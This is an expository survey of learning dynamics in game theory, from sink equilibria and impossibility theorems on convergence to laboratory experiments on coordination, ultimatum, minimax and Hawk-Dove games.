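Suppose a rock-paper-scissors population contains only Rock and Paper. Under the replicator equation, Paper takes over and Rock never becomes common again. But once nearly everyone plays Paper, a tiny jump can introduce a few Scissors players, who then take over, and another tiny jump can bring back Rock. The population can therefore return to its starting state, so that state is chain recurrent. In the stag hunt, a population with 50% stag hunters is not chain recurrent, because the share of stag hunters falls by 25 percentage points per unit of time there, too fast for tiny jumps to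 offset.

States that play can reach from each other in this way form a chain component. Conley proved that every path approaches the chain components, and that some quantity keeps falling as long as the path is outside them. Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out that, in this sense, every game behaves like a potential game.

The drawback is that a component can be very large. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, small jumps lead from any loop to any other, so all possible populations belong to one component. The prediction then rules out no population, while the Nash equilibrium at least gives the correct average shares.

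### The graph of profitable changes

Chain components are hard to calculate, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras looked for a simpler substitute. They use the kind of graph already described for Shapley's game, in which an arrow from one combination of pure strategies to another marks a change that raises the payoff of the player who makes it.

Suppose two players can each show Heads, show Tails or stay out. If they show the same side, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If they show different sides, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. If both stay out, each gets 2. If only one stays out, both get nothing.

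| | Heads | Tails | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here is the part of the graph that play cannot leave, with player 1's choice first:

```
Heads, Heads  →  Heads, Tails
      ↑                ↓                Out, Out
Tails, Heads  ←  Tails, Tails
```

Each of the other four combinations has two arrows into the cycle and one to both staying out. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that play can circulate among, but not leave, by following such arrows. The cycle of four is one sink equilibrium of this game, and both staying out is the other. A pure Nash equilibrium with strict preferences is a sink equilibrium with one member. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced sink equilibria in 2005.

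If play starts at one of the nine combinations at random and follows a random arrow at each step, it ends in the cycle 74% of the time and with both players out 26%. Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose describing a game by such probabilities. They do not require arrows to be equally likely, and they would ideally calculate the probabilities from the dynamic.

Calculating from the dynamic matters because the graph shows only which choice a player prefers, not by how much. If staying out together gave each player a payoff of 20 instead of 2, the graph and the 74% would be the same. But suppose both players follow the replicator equation, start with the same probability of showing a coin, and choose each side equally often. They end up staying out if that probability is below 1/2 when the payoff is 2, and below 10/11 when it is 20.

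The game has three Nash equilibria: both players stay out, both toss a fair coin, or each stays out half the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The first is a sink equilibrium, and the second is the state around which the players circle in the other sink. Play that starts slightly away from the third can end in either sink, so the graph gives it no weight.

Every game has at least one sink equilibrium, and a computer can quickly find them all from the payoff table. Papadimitriou and Piliouras also proved that a noisy version of multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm that resembles the replicator equation in discrete time, almost certainly ends up in a sink equilibrium.

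### The impossibility theorem of 2023

The 2018 paper cited a 2012 proof by Michel Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin that no dynamic can lead to equilibrium in every game. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the published argument was incomplete and proved a theorem of this kind by a different method. Their theorem covers dynamics in which each player's adjustment depends on everyone's payoffs, which Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem on uncoupled dynamics does not.

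It uses a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria, and they form a ring:

```
AA – AC – BC – BB – CB – CA – back to AA
```

Neighbouring equilibria in the ring differ in one player's choice, and every mixture of the two choices is also an equilibrium. For instance, between AA and AC, player 1 plays A and player 2 gets 1 from either A or C. If player 2 plays C with probability *q*, player 1 gets 1 − 2*q* from A, −1 from B and 1 − 3*q* from C, so A is always a best response. The equilibria therefore form one continuous closed loop.

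Milionis and colleagues consider continuous, deterministic dynamics in which every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. They define such a dynamic as convergent if some continuous function decreases whenever play is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They proved that no such dynamic converges in this game.

Suppose one did. After a long enough time, play from every starting state will be inside a thin tube around the ring, where the quantity is close to its minimum. Lay a loop of string along the ring. The space of all mixed strategies has no holes, so we can shrink the string to a point within it. Then run the dynamic for that same long time from every position the string passes through as it shrinks. The original loop stays where it is, because equilibria are at rest, and all the later positions end up inside the tube. This would let us shrink the string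 to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the string goes all the way round the tube's hole.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of convergence. Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam independently suggested a dynamic that seems to contradict it. In this dynamic, the ring of equilibria is the rim of a disc, and play inside the disc moves straight up until it reaches the rim. If play from outside the disc moves toward it, all paths end at an equilibrium. But states just above the bottom of the rim move to the top, so the quantity would have to be lower at the top than at the bottom, while the definition requires it to be equal. Small jumps along the rim can also carry play from the top back to the bottom, from where it may cross the disc again.

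The theorem therefore rules out a dynamic that keeps play at or near the equilibria despite small disturbances, but this game does have dynamics in which every undisturbed path ends at an equilibrium. The paper's informal summary, that every dynamic must fail from certain starting points, is true only under the stricter definition. The theorem also requires that play starting at any equilibrium stays there. Without this condition, a dynamic could move play straight to one chosen equilibrium from every starting point.

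The result extends to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, this amount can be as large as about 0.09. This version also applies to all games with payoffs close enough to those in the table, but it needs the stronger assumption that all approximate equilibria are at rest. The theorem does not cover random dynamics. Players who jump to random strategies until they are close to an equilibrium will get there eventually, but it can take exponentially long.

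### Convergent dynamics and the cost of each step

Kohlberg and Mertens's game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain coincidences that almost any small change would remove. Drawing payoffs at random from a continuous range would almost never produce such a game, but that does not make degenerate games rare in economics. The entry game discussed earlier is also degenerate, since it has infinitely many equilibria.

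Milionis and colleagues constructed a convergent dynamic for every non-degenerate game. They choose one equilibrium and let play move straight toward it, so the distance to that equilibrium falls as long as play is moving. Play slows as the players' possible gains from switching strategies shrink, so it stops at any equilibrium on the way.

This dynamic is not a believable account of learning. In the game with coins, the chosen equilibrium could be the one in which both players stay out. If each player shows a coin 90% of the time, with Heads and Tails equally likely, showing a coin earns 1.8 on average and staying out earns 0.2, yet the dynamic makes both players stay out more often. Someone also has to find the equilibrium first, which is the PPAD-complete problem again.

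Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, asked whether any convergent dynamic can avoid this computational difficulty. They call a dynamic locally tractable if a computer can calculate each step in polynomial time. Their Impossibility Conjecture states that if a locally tractable dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. The conjecture does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because a dynamic could have easy steps and still need exponentially many of them.

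Papadimitriou and Piliouras had made a similar conjecture in 2018, on the condition that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) showed why that was the wrong condition. A fast method for finding equilibria would be enough to build a convergent dynamic for non-degenerate games, and such a method could exist even if P and NP differ.

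Biggar and colleagues proved results of this kind for three families of dynamics. If steps in the first family were easy to compute, P would equal PPAD. Easy steps in either of the other two would imply a different conclusion that is also unlikely.

- In the first family, play moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium. A single step from any state gives a line that passes through this equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues found a fast way to list all the equilibria on a line, so if the step were easy to calculate, finding an equilibrium would be too.
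- In the second, they divide the space of mixed strategies into regions and let play in each region move toward a different equilibrium, with the directions blended near the borders. An easily calculated step would reveal whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard question. All of NP would then have fast randomised algorithms.
- The third consists of dynamics that come with an easily calculated quantity that changes in one direction until play reaches equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium would then be a matter of improving a score step by step until no improvement is possible. Theorists doubt that every problem in PPAD has this form.

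For dynamics in general, they showed that one common kind of proof is unlikely to work. Suppose Alice claims to have a convergent dynamic, and Bob tries to find an equilibrium by asking her for the next step from states he chooses. Alice can reply with tiny steps of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which Bob could have calculated himself. If P and PPAD differ, there are games in which Bob learns too little from polynomially many questions to find an equilibrium, yet Alice can still complete her answers into a convergent dynamic. A proof would therefore have to use something other than answers of this kind. The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026.

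### Do sink equilibria match the replicator's attractors?

Biggar and Shames had proved that every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game has only finitely many attractors. They conjectured a one-to-one correspondence, with each attractor containing exactly one sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved this conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*.

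Their three-player counterexample contains a small game that we can describe as a vote. Each player says Yes or No, and everyone gets 1 if the number of Yes votes is odd and 0 if it is even. If all three say No, any one of them gains by switching to Yes. After that, nobody gains from another switch, so no sequence of arrows leads from three No votes to three Yes votes.

The replicator equation behaves differently if all three say Yes with the same probability *w*. Saying Yes then earns (1 − 2*w*)² more on average than saying No. This is never negative, so *w* rises from any small value toward one half, where play comes to rest. A tiny push beyond one half sends it to three Yes votes. In the full game, which gives two of the players a third strategy, three No votes and three Yes votes belong to different sink equilibria. Any attractor that contains the first must also contain the second, so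 attractors and sink equilibria cannot match one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a more complicated two-player counterexample.

They gave a condition under which the match does hold in two-player games. The condition applies to blocks of two strategies per player in which three of the four outcomes belong to the sink equilibrium. The two players' gains from moving away from the corner opposite the missing outcome must sum to zero or less. In the earlier version of Shapley's game, for example, the outcome where the Copier plays 2 and the Leader plays 1 is missing from the cycle. At the opposite corner, the Copier would gain 1 by switching and the Leader would lose 1, so the condition holds. It also holds in all zero-sum and potential games, and a computer can check it quickly.

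Attractors can give a less precise prediction than deleting dominated strategies does. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game with a dominated strategy that the replicator equation eliminates whenever all strategies are present at the start. Yet the arrows connect all the outcomes, so the game's only attractor is the entire space, including the dominated strategy.

### Testing whether a cycle lasts

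Cycles are the simplest outcome after a single resting point. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, found a test for whether play will keep following a given cycle of outcomes. Under the best-response dynamic, players switch when another strategy has earned more in total, so each circuit of the cycle multiplies the accumulated payoffs by a fixed matrix. The cycle is stable if one pattern of payoffs grows with each circuit, faster than any other, and players who start from that pattern switch in the cycle's order. Small deviations then become negligible as the payoffs grow.

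In the run of Shapley's game given earlier, each stretch of repeated choices eventually becomes about 2.55 times as long as the one before. A full cycle of six stretches therefore multiplies the accumulated payoffs by about 273, and the cycle is stable. In matching pennies the factor is exactly 1, so play stays on whichever loop it started on.

Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the same cycles are stable under the replicator equation, so the result does not depend on which of the two rules players follow. They also proved that a cycle of more than four outcomes is always stable if it is a sink equilibrium, whatever the sizes of the payoffs, and is then also an attractor of the replicator equation. This covers Shapley's game and Jordan's three-player game. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues had shown in 2011 that in versions of Jordan's game the payoffs on the cycle can exceed the equilibrium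 payoffs by any factor. Predictions based on the Nash equilibrium can therefore be wrong about players' payoffs as well as their behavior.

### Unstable equilibria in potential games

Potential games have long been the best case for Nash equilibrium, because play cannot cycle if players improve their choices one at a time. Theorists measure the harm done by selfish behaviour in such games with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Piliouras and colleagues showed in July 2026 that the equilibria used to calculate this ratio may be ones that play would never reach.

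In a standard example, three drivers each choose between a short route of two road segments and a long route of three, and the delay on a segment equals the number of drivers on it. The short routes do not overlap, so if everyone takes one, each driver is delayed by 2. If everyone takes the long route, each driver has one segment alone and shares each of the other two with one other driver, for a delay of 5. A driver who switched to the short route would also be delayed by 5, because others are already using its segments. Everyone taking the long route is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 5/2. This is the worst possible ratio when delays increase linearly with traffic.

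Suppose, however, that each of the other drivers takes the short route with probability *s*. The short route then has an average delay of 5 − 3*s* and the long one 5 + *s*, so the short route is better whenever *s* is above zero. Play moves away from the bad equilibrium and ends at the good one. Piliouras and colleagues proved that the pure equilibria that produce the worst-case ratios in such games are unstable in general, and almost no starting point leads to them.

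Dynamics can also lead to worse outcomes than equilibrium. When very many drivers react strongly and simultaneously to the same delays, they overshoot, and play can become chaotic. Piliouras and colleagues found that in some networks the average delay is then 2*ᵖ* times the lowest possible, if delays rise with the *p*th power of traffic. For a fourth power, that is 16 times, compared with about 2.15 times at the worst equilibrium. If the drivers react gently enough, play converges.

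### The case for keeping Nash equilibrium

Learning does reach Nash equilibrium in several important classes of games. Biggar and Shames note that a game has a potential, at least in the sense that some ranking of outcomes always rises when a player switches to a better strategy, exactly when the graph whose arrows mark these switches has no cycles. Berger proved that fictitious play converges in such games, and also in two-player games where one player has only two strategies. In those two-player games, the players' choices may cycle through four outcomes forever, but the frequencies of those choices approach an equilibrium.

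Nash equilibrium is also useful when play does not converge to it. It provides a test of whether any player could gain by changing strategy, without assuming anything about how people learn. If a prediction fails this test, some player has a reason to deviate from it. In the coin game, a player who knew that the other was about to switch from Heads to Tails could profit by moving first. Papadimitriou and Piliouras acknowledge this objection and reply that such foresight would be a new dynamic. They hope that similar results would hold for it, but this is still a conjecture.

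The computational advantage of sink equilibria also shrinks when there are many players. A computer can find them in about the time it takes to read the payoff table, but with 50 players and two strategies each, the table has about 10¹⁵ entries. Alex Fabrikant and Papadimitriou proved in 2008 that even basic questions about sink equilibria can be extremely hard to answer when a game has a shorter description, such as a road map and a list of drivers.

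Sink equilibria and attractors do not solve the selection problem either. In the stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare are both sink equilibria. If every initial share of stag hunters is equally likely, the replicator equation leads to stag 25% of the time and hare 75% of the time, but a different assumption about the initial share would give different percentages. Papadimitriou and Piliouras consider it progress that the problem now has a definite mathematical form.

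The most serious objection is that the meaning of a game depends on the theorist's choice of dynamic. Biggar and colleagues recommend the replicator equation, partly because it does not depend on the units of payoff. Under that equation, the meaning of rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes is the whole range of possible populations, but under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic it is a single point, the Nash equilibrium. Theorists need evidence about how people actually adjust before they can replace equilibrium with the long-run behavior of a dynamic.

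## Laboratory experiments on reaching and choosing an equilibrium

Experiments are one source of that evidence, because an experimenter can pay people according to a payoff table, let them play the same game many times and record every choice. In *Does Game Theory Work?*, Binmore recalls that the conventional wisdom in the 1980s was that game theory would not work in the laboratory. He argues that it can often predict the behaviour of experienced players very well in favourable settings. That leaves open how inexperienced players reach an equilibrium, and which one they reach if there are several.

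### The minimum-effort game

A classic experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used a larger version of the stag hunt. Undergraduates in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7. The lowest effort in the group determined what the group produced, and each student paid for their own effort:

```
payoff = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)
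```

If everyone chooses 7, each student earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A student does best by matching the lowest effort among the others, so the game has seven pure equilibria, one for each effort level. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort, and the group played again.

Most groups then played with effort free of charge, and again with the original cost. Some students finally played in pairs, either with the same partner throughout or with a new one each round. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives these figures:

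| | Chose 7 in round 1 | Chose 1 in round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large group** | 31% | 2% | 72% reached 1 within ten rounds |
| **Large group, free effort** | 84% | 5% | 96% reached 7 by round 5 |
| **Large group, cost restored** | 25% | 37% | 84% reached 1 within five rounds |
| **Pairs, new partner each round** | 37% | 23% | no clear trend |
| **Pairs, same partner** | 42% | 26% | 90% reached 7 within seven rounds |

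The students evidently understood the payoffs, since nearly all of them chose 7 when effort cost nothing. But even a group that had just worked at full effort could not keep it up once they had to pay for it.

The students' first-round choices were about right for a pair but much too high for a large group. Raising one's effort by a unit gains 10 cents if everyone else is already at the higher level and loses 10 cents otherwise, so it pays only if the chance of that exceeds one half. Of the 107 students in the first row, 72% chose at least 5 and 40% chose at least 6, so someone paired with one of them at random should have chosen 5. In a group with 14 others, the best choice would have been 2, because the chance that all 14 had chosen at least 3 was only 39%.

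### Why refinements gave no prediction

All seven equilibria are strict, so they all pass Selten's trembling-hand test and Kohlberg and Mertens's stricter one. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, in which everyone chooses effort 7, but only 31% of the students in the large groups chose 7 at first, and few kept choosing it. Without its priority for payoff dominance, the theory selects the equilibrium in which everyone chooses effort 1. Most of these students were choosing 1 by the end, though only 2% had at first.

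Evolutionary stability comes closer to an explanation. If everyone in a large group chooses 7 and one member drops to 6, that member's payoff falls from $1.30 to $1.20, but everyone else's falls to $1.10. The one who dropped is now the best paid, so under natural selection the lower effort would spread. The same happens at every effort above 1. Crawford points out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because students, unlike mutants, choose their effort, and the first to drop would have to give up 10 cents voluntarily.

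Crawford's answer is that people choose their efforts but not their beliefs. After each round, players revise what they expect of the others, and they do not all draw the same conclusion from the same announcement. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, writes each player's new effort as

```
new effort = β × (last announced minimum) + (1 − β) × (own last effort) + shock
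```

The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly players respond to the announcement. The shock is a random amount, different for each player, that stands for the player's private interpretation. (The full equation also has a term for any trend that all players share.)

If three players choose efforts of 7, 5 and 4 and β is one half, then without shocks they move to 5.5, 4.5 and 4. The minimum stays at 4 and the others converge to it. If a shock lowers the middle player's effort by 1, to 3.5, that becomes the new minimum and everyone starts moving towards it. The minimum can rise again only if every player at the bottom increases their effort and nobody else drops to the level they left.

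In a large group, the minimum can fall often even if each player rarely drops below it. If 14 players are above the minimum and each has a 5% chance of dropping below it, the minimum has a 51% chance of falling. If each has an 8% chance, it has a 69% chance of falling. In the first set of large-group games, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it still could, which is also 69%. It rose in only 1 of 102 rounds in all the large-group games with costly effort. Since nobody can observe the 8%, the match shows only that the mechanism is plausible. Crawford later estimated the size of the shocks from the data and found that they declined steadily to zero, so play eventually locked in on an equilibrium. In models of stochastic stability, by contrast, errors never stop.

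The same rule explains a different result in groups of nine, whose payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the minimum. Shocks that push some players' effort up and others' down hardly move the median. In all 27 runs of these games, 195 rounds in total, the median stayed at its first value, and nearly every player converged to it.

The equilibrium a group reached also depended on what it had played before. Three groups played a median game, then a version that paid nothing to anyone who missed the median, then the first game again. Two of them began at medians of 4 and 5, rose to 7 in the second game and stayed at 7 when the old payoffs returned. The third remained at 5 throughout. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues deliberately created such a history by conditioning different subjects to use four different ways of dividing the gains in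 a bargaining game that Nash had introduced. The subjects then played on for an extended period, and in the long run the median subject behaved as though optimising.

Researchers now call players' doubts about each other's choices strategic uncertainty. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) examines its role in equilibrium selection in repeated games, where the folk theorem allows even more equilibria.

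### One kind of equilibrium, three different results

Subgame perfection does not distinguish between the seven equilibria of the minimum-effort game, but it predicts that proposers in the ultimatum game will keep almost everything, which people don't do. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) compares the ultimatum game with two games in which an equally lopsided prediction is accurate. The data came from earlier experiments by Roth and others, in which subjects played ten rounds against changing opponents.

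In the ultimatum game, the proposer divided 1,000 tokens. In the first round, proposers in all four countries studied most often demanded 500 for themselves. By the tenth round, the most common demand was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel and was split between 550 and 600 in Japan.

In the market game, buyers (usually nine) bid for an object worth 1,000 tokens to each of them, and the seller could accept or reject the highest bid. In equilibrium, the seller should get nearly all of that value. By the tenth round, the share of bids at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40% to over 70% across countries.

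The third was the best-shot game. One player decides how many units of a shared good to provide, and a second player sees this and then decides how many to provide. Both benefit only from the larger of the two amounts. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player provides nothing and earns $3.70, while the second provides four units and earns $0.42. By round 10, this was the most common outcome, and when players knew each other's payoffs, every first player had learned to provide nothing.

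### A numerical example of reinforcement

Roth and Erev explained all three results with a learning rule that ignores what players know about each other. Each player has a number, called a propensity, for each strategy, and plays each strategy with a probability equal to its propensity divided by the sum of all the player's propensities. After each round, the player adds the payoff earned to the propensity of the strategy used.

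Suppose a proposer dividing a sum of 10 has propensities of 5 for demanding 5, 3 for demanding 6 and 2 for demanding 9, which give probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the proposer demands 5 and the responder accepts, the payoff of 5 raises the first propensity to 10, and the probabilities become 67%, 20% and 13%. If the proposer then demands 9 and the responder refuses, the payoff is zero and the propensities stay the same, so a demand of 9 becomes less likely only when other demands succeed.

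The responder learns much more slowly. Suppose a responder has a propensity of 5 for accepting any demand and 5 for refusing anything above half. Accepting a demand of 9 earns only 1, so the probability of accepting any demand rises from 50% to 55%. Proposers therefore give up extreme demands before responders learn to accept them, as can also happen under the replicator equation. Learning also slows as the propensities grow. If a player's propensities total 510 and one strategy has half of that, a payoff of 5 raises the strategy's probability from 50% to only 50.5%.

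The gap between the games comes largely from how much the first player can earn by conceding. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who can safely get 5 should demand 9 only if responders accept more than 56% of the time. In the best-shot game, a first player who provides four units earns just $0.42, so providing nothing is better if the second player then provides four units more than 11% of the time. Few second players refuse often enough to make providing nothing the worse choice. In the market game, a losing bid earns nothing, and all buyers see the winning price. In Roth and Erev's simulation, every buyer reinforced that price, and bids quickly climbed to the top.

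Roth and Erev estimated the starting propensities from the first two rounds in each country and simulated the rest. The simulated Israeli proposers usually switched from demanding 5 to demanding 6 by about the fourth round, while the Slovenian ones typically still demanded 5 after 1,000 rounds. Demanding 6 was more profitable in both countries. With demands rounded to tenths of the total, proposers who asked for 6 in the first two rounds averaged 5.6 in Israel and 5.0 in Slovenia, compared with 4.5 and 4.0 for those who asked for 5. But Slovenian proposers asked for 6 less often. In Slovenia, 20% of early demands were for 6 and 60% for 5, compared with 28% and 37% in Israel. Under reinforcement, a player must try a good strategy often enough to build it up.

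The model explains why refusals persist in one game and matter so little in another. It does not explain why responders refuse money in the first place, which it takes from the data. Resentment of unfair offers may well be the reason.

Roth and Erev also tried versions of the rule with different long-run behaviour. In five simulations that began at random and let players slowly forget the past, proposers ended up demanding 9, as subgame perfection predicts, but this took up to a million rounds. Over the first few hundred rounds the versions looked much the same, so an experiment of ten rounds could not have distinguished them, although theorems about their long-run behaviour would have.

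### Does play approach minimax?

Players are most likely to reach equilibrium in zero-sum games, because Robinson's theorem guarantees that at least one simple learning rule approaches it. In these games, a player's equilibrium strategy is also the minimax strategy, which minimizes the largest average loss the opponent can inflict.

In 1987 Barry O'Neill tested the equilibrium prediction with a card game. Two players each hold an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and each shows one card. The first player wins if both show Jokers, or if neither does and the cards differ. In equilibrium both players show the Joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20%, and every card then gives the first player a 40% chance of winning. O'Neill found that average play was close to these frequencies.

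Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reexamined the data and found less support for minimax play. A minimax player draws each card independently of earlier rounds, but players' choices were strongly correlated from one round to the next, and several players responded to their opponent's past moves. Brown and Rosenthal took this to mean that the players did not believe they were facing a minimax opponent. They also found no sign that play moved closer to minimax with experience.

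In *Does Minimax Work?*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001) reported the opposite overall result, with play in their experimental two-person zero-sum games moving towards the minimax prediction. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because average frequencies can approach equilibrium while individual sequences remain predictable, as in fictitious play of rock-paper-scissors. A result that supports minimax frequencies is therefore good evidence that equilibrium predicts averages, but weaker evidence that people choose at random or have worked out the right probabilities.

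Some of the agreement with minimax may come from the choice of game. People come closer to minimax when the predicted probabilities are nearly equal, and someone who knew nothing about the game might choose all the cards equally often.

In *Experientia docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional footballers play a laboratory game with the same structure as one they face in their work. The professionals' strategies earned nearly equal payoffs and their choices were independent from round to round, while college students played very differently. But in 2010 John Wooders re-examined the data from O'Neill's card game, which the professionals had also played. He found that many professionals had overused a card in one half of the experiment and underused it in the other, so their overall averages looked closer to equilibrium than their play had been.

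### How researchers infer the rule

Many learning rules lead to the same equilibrium, so the final frequencies say little about which one people use. Researchers look instead at how a player's choice changes after a particular result. The stag hunt, with 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, shows how two rounds can separate three rules:

| Last round | Reinforcement | Copy whoever earned more | Best response to the last choice |
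|---|---|---|---|
| **Player hunted hare, partner stag** | hare more likely | hare | stag |
| **Player hunted stag, partner hare** | no change | hare | hare |

Real choices are noisier than this, so researchers fit each rule to thousands of choices and compare how much probability it gave to what people actually did. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* combines two of the rules in one equation. Each strategy has an attraction, and strategies with higher attractions are more likely to be chosen next time. After each round,

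```
new attraction = (φ × N × old attraction + w × payoff) / (ρ × N + 1)
```

*N* measures accumulated experience, and φ and ρ determine how quickly past experience is discounted. The weight *w* is 1 for the payoff of the strategy the player used and δ for the payoffs the other strategies would have earned. If δ is 0, only the strategy used gains, as in reinforcement. If δ is 1 and ρ equals φ, the player in effect forms beliefs from the opponent's past choices, as in fictitious play. A player with δ = 0.5 who hunts hare against a stag hunter adds 3 for hare and 2 for stag, before discounting.

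The equation's parameters were estimated from part of each of three data sets and then used to predict the rest, which guards against fitting noise. The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people seem to give some weight to payoffs they missed, but less than to payoffs they received. The data generally rejected both special cases, although belief-based learning did better in some constant-sum games.

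In Sarin and Vahid's simpler model, a player keeps one estimate of each strategy's payoff and picks the strategy with the highest estimate. With only one parameter, the model fitted data that Erev and Roth had used for their own model better than the alternatives did.

The ranking of learning models changes with the game. Crawford reports that plain reinforcement adjusts about ten times too slowly to match the large minimum-effort groups. It does much better if players adjust as though they had used the most successful strategy in the group. The students in those groups had the whole payoff table and could see what their best response would have been, whereas a proposer in the ultimatum game never learns which other demands the responder would have accepted. Nagel (1998) compared learning models using centipede games, in which players decide when to stop and split a growing pie. Players'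 next choice depended on whether they had stopped before or after their opponent.

To measure imitation, experimenters have to let subjects see what others do. In 2010 Arne Traulsen and co-authors placed people on a virtual grid, where they played a game of cooperation with their neighbours and saw what the neighbours chose and earned. Researchers can use such data to estimate how the chance of copying a neighbour depends on the difference in earnings. When a player and all the neighbours have made the same choice, the player has no different choice to copy, so a switch must be exploration or error. These spontaneous switches were more frequent than many models assume, which is a problem for predictions that rely on mistakes becoming very rare.

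### From the laboratory to play outside it

Experimenters can change one thing at a time, which let van Huyck and colleagues attribute the fall in effort to its cost and to the size of the group. They can also start many groups on the same game and see how often each outcome occurs. But they cannot reproduce the history that people bring with them. The differences between countries in the ultimatum game already existed in the opening rounds, and the learning rule only carried them into later rounds.

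Most of these experiments lasted about ten rounds, too few to test claims about the long run, but real situations may not give players much longer. Roth had studied the history of several annual labour markets, and none had lasted more than fifty years without changing enough to become a different game. For that reason, Roth and Erev thought the path of play over tens or hundreds of rounds mattered more than its long-run limit.

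Outside the laboratory, people also have some choice about which game to play. In another experiment that Crawford describes, 18 subjects bid in each period for nine places in the median game. They bid the price up to a level they could recover only if everyone chose 7, and all eight groups then reached that equilibrium within three to five periods. Without the auction, all six groups had ended up with lower payoffs. The auction selected the most optimistic players, and each of them could infer from the price that the others were optimistic too. Employees also choose to join their firm, but they rarely know what their colleagues gave up to be there.

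## Laboratory experiments on cycles

At the mixed equilibrium of Hawk-Dove or rock-paper-scissors, players lose nothing by switching strategies, so a group can drift away more easily than from a strict equilibrium. Whether it returns depends on how people react to the drift. Since the 1990s, economists have tested in the laboratory whether groups settle at such equilibria or keep cycling around them.

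### Hawk-Dove with one group and with two

Daniel Friedman's *Equilibrium in Evolutionary Games* (1996) reports on 26 sessions with 6 to 24 players each. Groups typically reached the Nash equilibria that evolutionary dynamics select, especially when each player's payoff was an average over all opponents. At mixed equilibria, players mostly specialised in different strategies rather than all randomising in the same way.

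The results for Hawk-Dove, summarised in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), were less clear. In single groups, almost seven eighths of cases came within two players of the mixed equilibrium, but fewer than a third came within one. When members of one group met only members of another, one group should have become all Hawks and the other all Doves. Only 14% of cases came within one player of that outcome, and 81% stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium. Each game lasted only 10 to 16 rounds, which may have been too few for the groups to separate.

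Oprea and colleagues therefore let people play almost continuously. In eight sessions, usually with 12 students each, they ran 20 periods of two minutes. Students could switch strategy whenever they liked and saw their payoffs change at once. The payoffs were:

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 15 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 9 |

If a share *s* of the opponents play Hawk, a Hawk earns 6 − 9*s* more than a Dove, so the mixed equilibrium has two thirds Hawks. In half of the periods, every student played against all the others. In the other half, the software split the students into two groups of six, and each played only against the other group. The instructions described both arrangements but did not identify the one in use, and the screen looked the same in both.

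Splitting the players into two groups that play only each other makes the mixed equilibrium unstable. In a single group with 70% Hawks, Hawks earn 0.3 less than Doves, so some switch to Dove and the share of Hawks falls back. Now suppose 70% of the first group and 63% of the second play Hawk. Hawks in the first group face opponents who are 63% Hawks, so they earn 0.33 more than Doves and their share rises. Hawks in the second group face opponents who are 70% Hawks, so they earn 0.3 less than Doves and their share falls. The gap widens until one group is all Hawks and the other all Doves. Sugden's property convention spreads through the same feedback, with people who arrived first taking the role of the first group.

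This holds under any rule that moves people toward the strategy with the higher payoff. If people meet members of both groups, the gap between the groups widens near the mixed equilibrium when more than half of their encounters are with the other group. *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games* examines such intermediate cases in theory and in a continuous-time experiment.

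In the undivided group, where everyone played everyone, the share of Hawks reached two thirds within a few seconds and stayed there. When the students were divided, the two groups drew apart, and by the end of a period the share of Hawks was about 60 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. The same two sets of students differed by only 23 points when undivided, close to the 21 or so expected by chance. The separation was incomplete, with two or three of the 12 students still playing the strategy less common in their group, but it was still growing when the periods ended.

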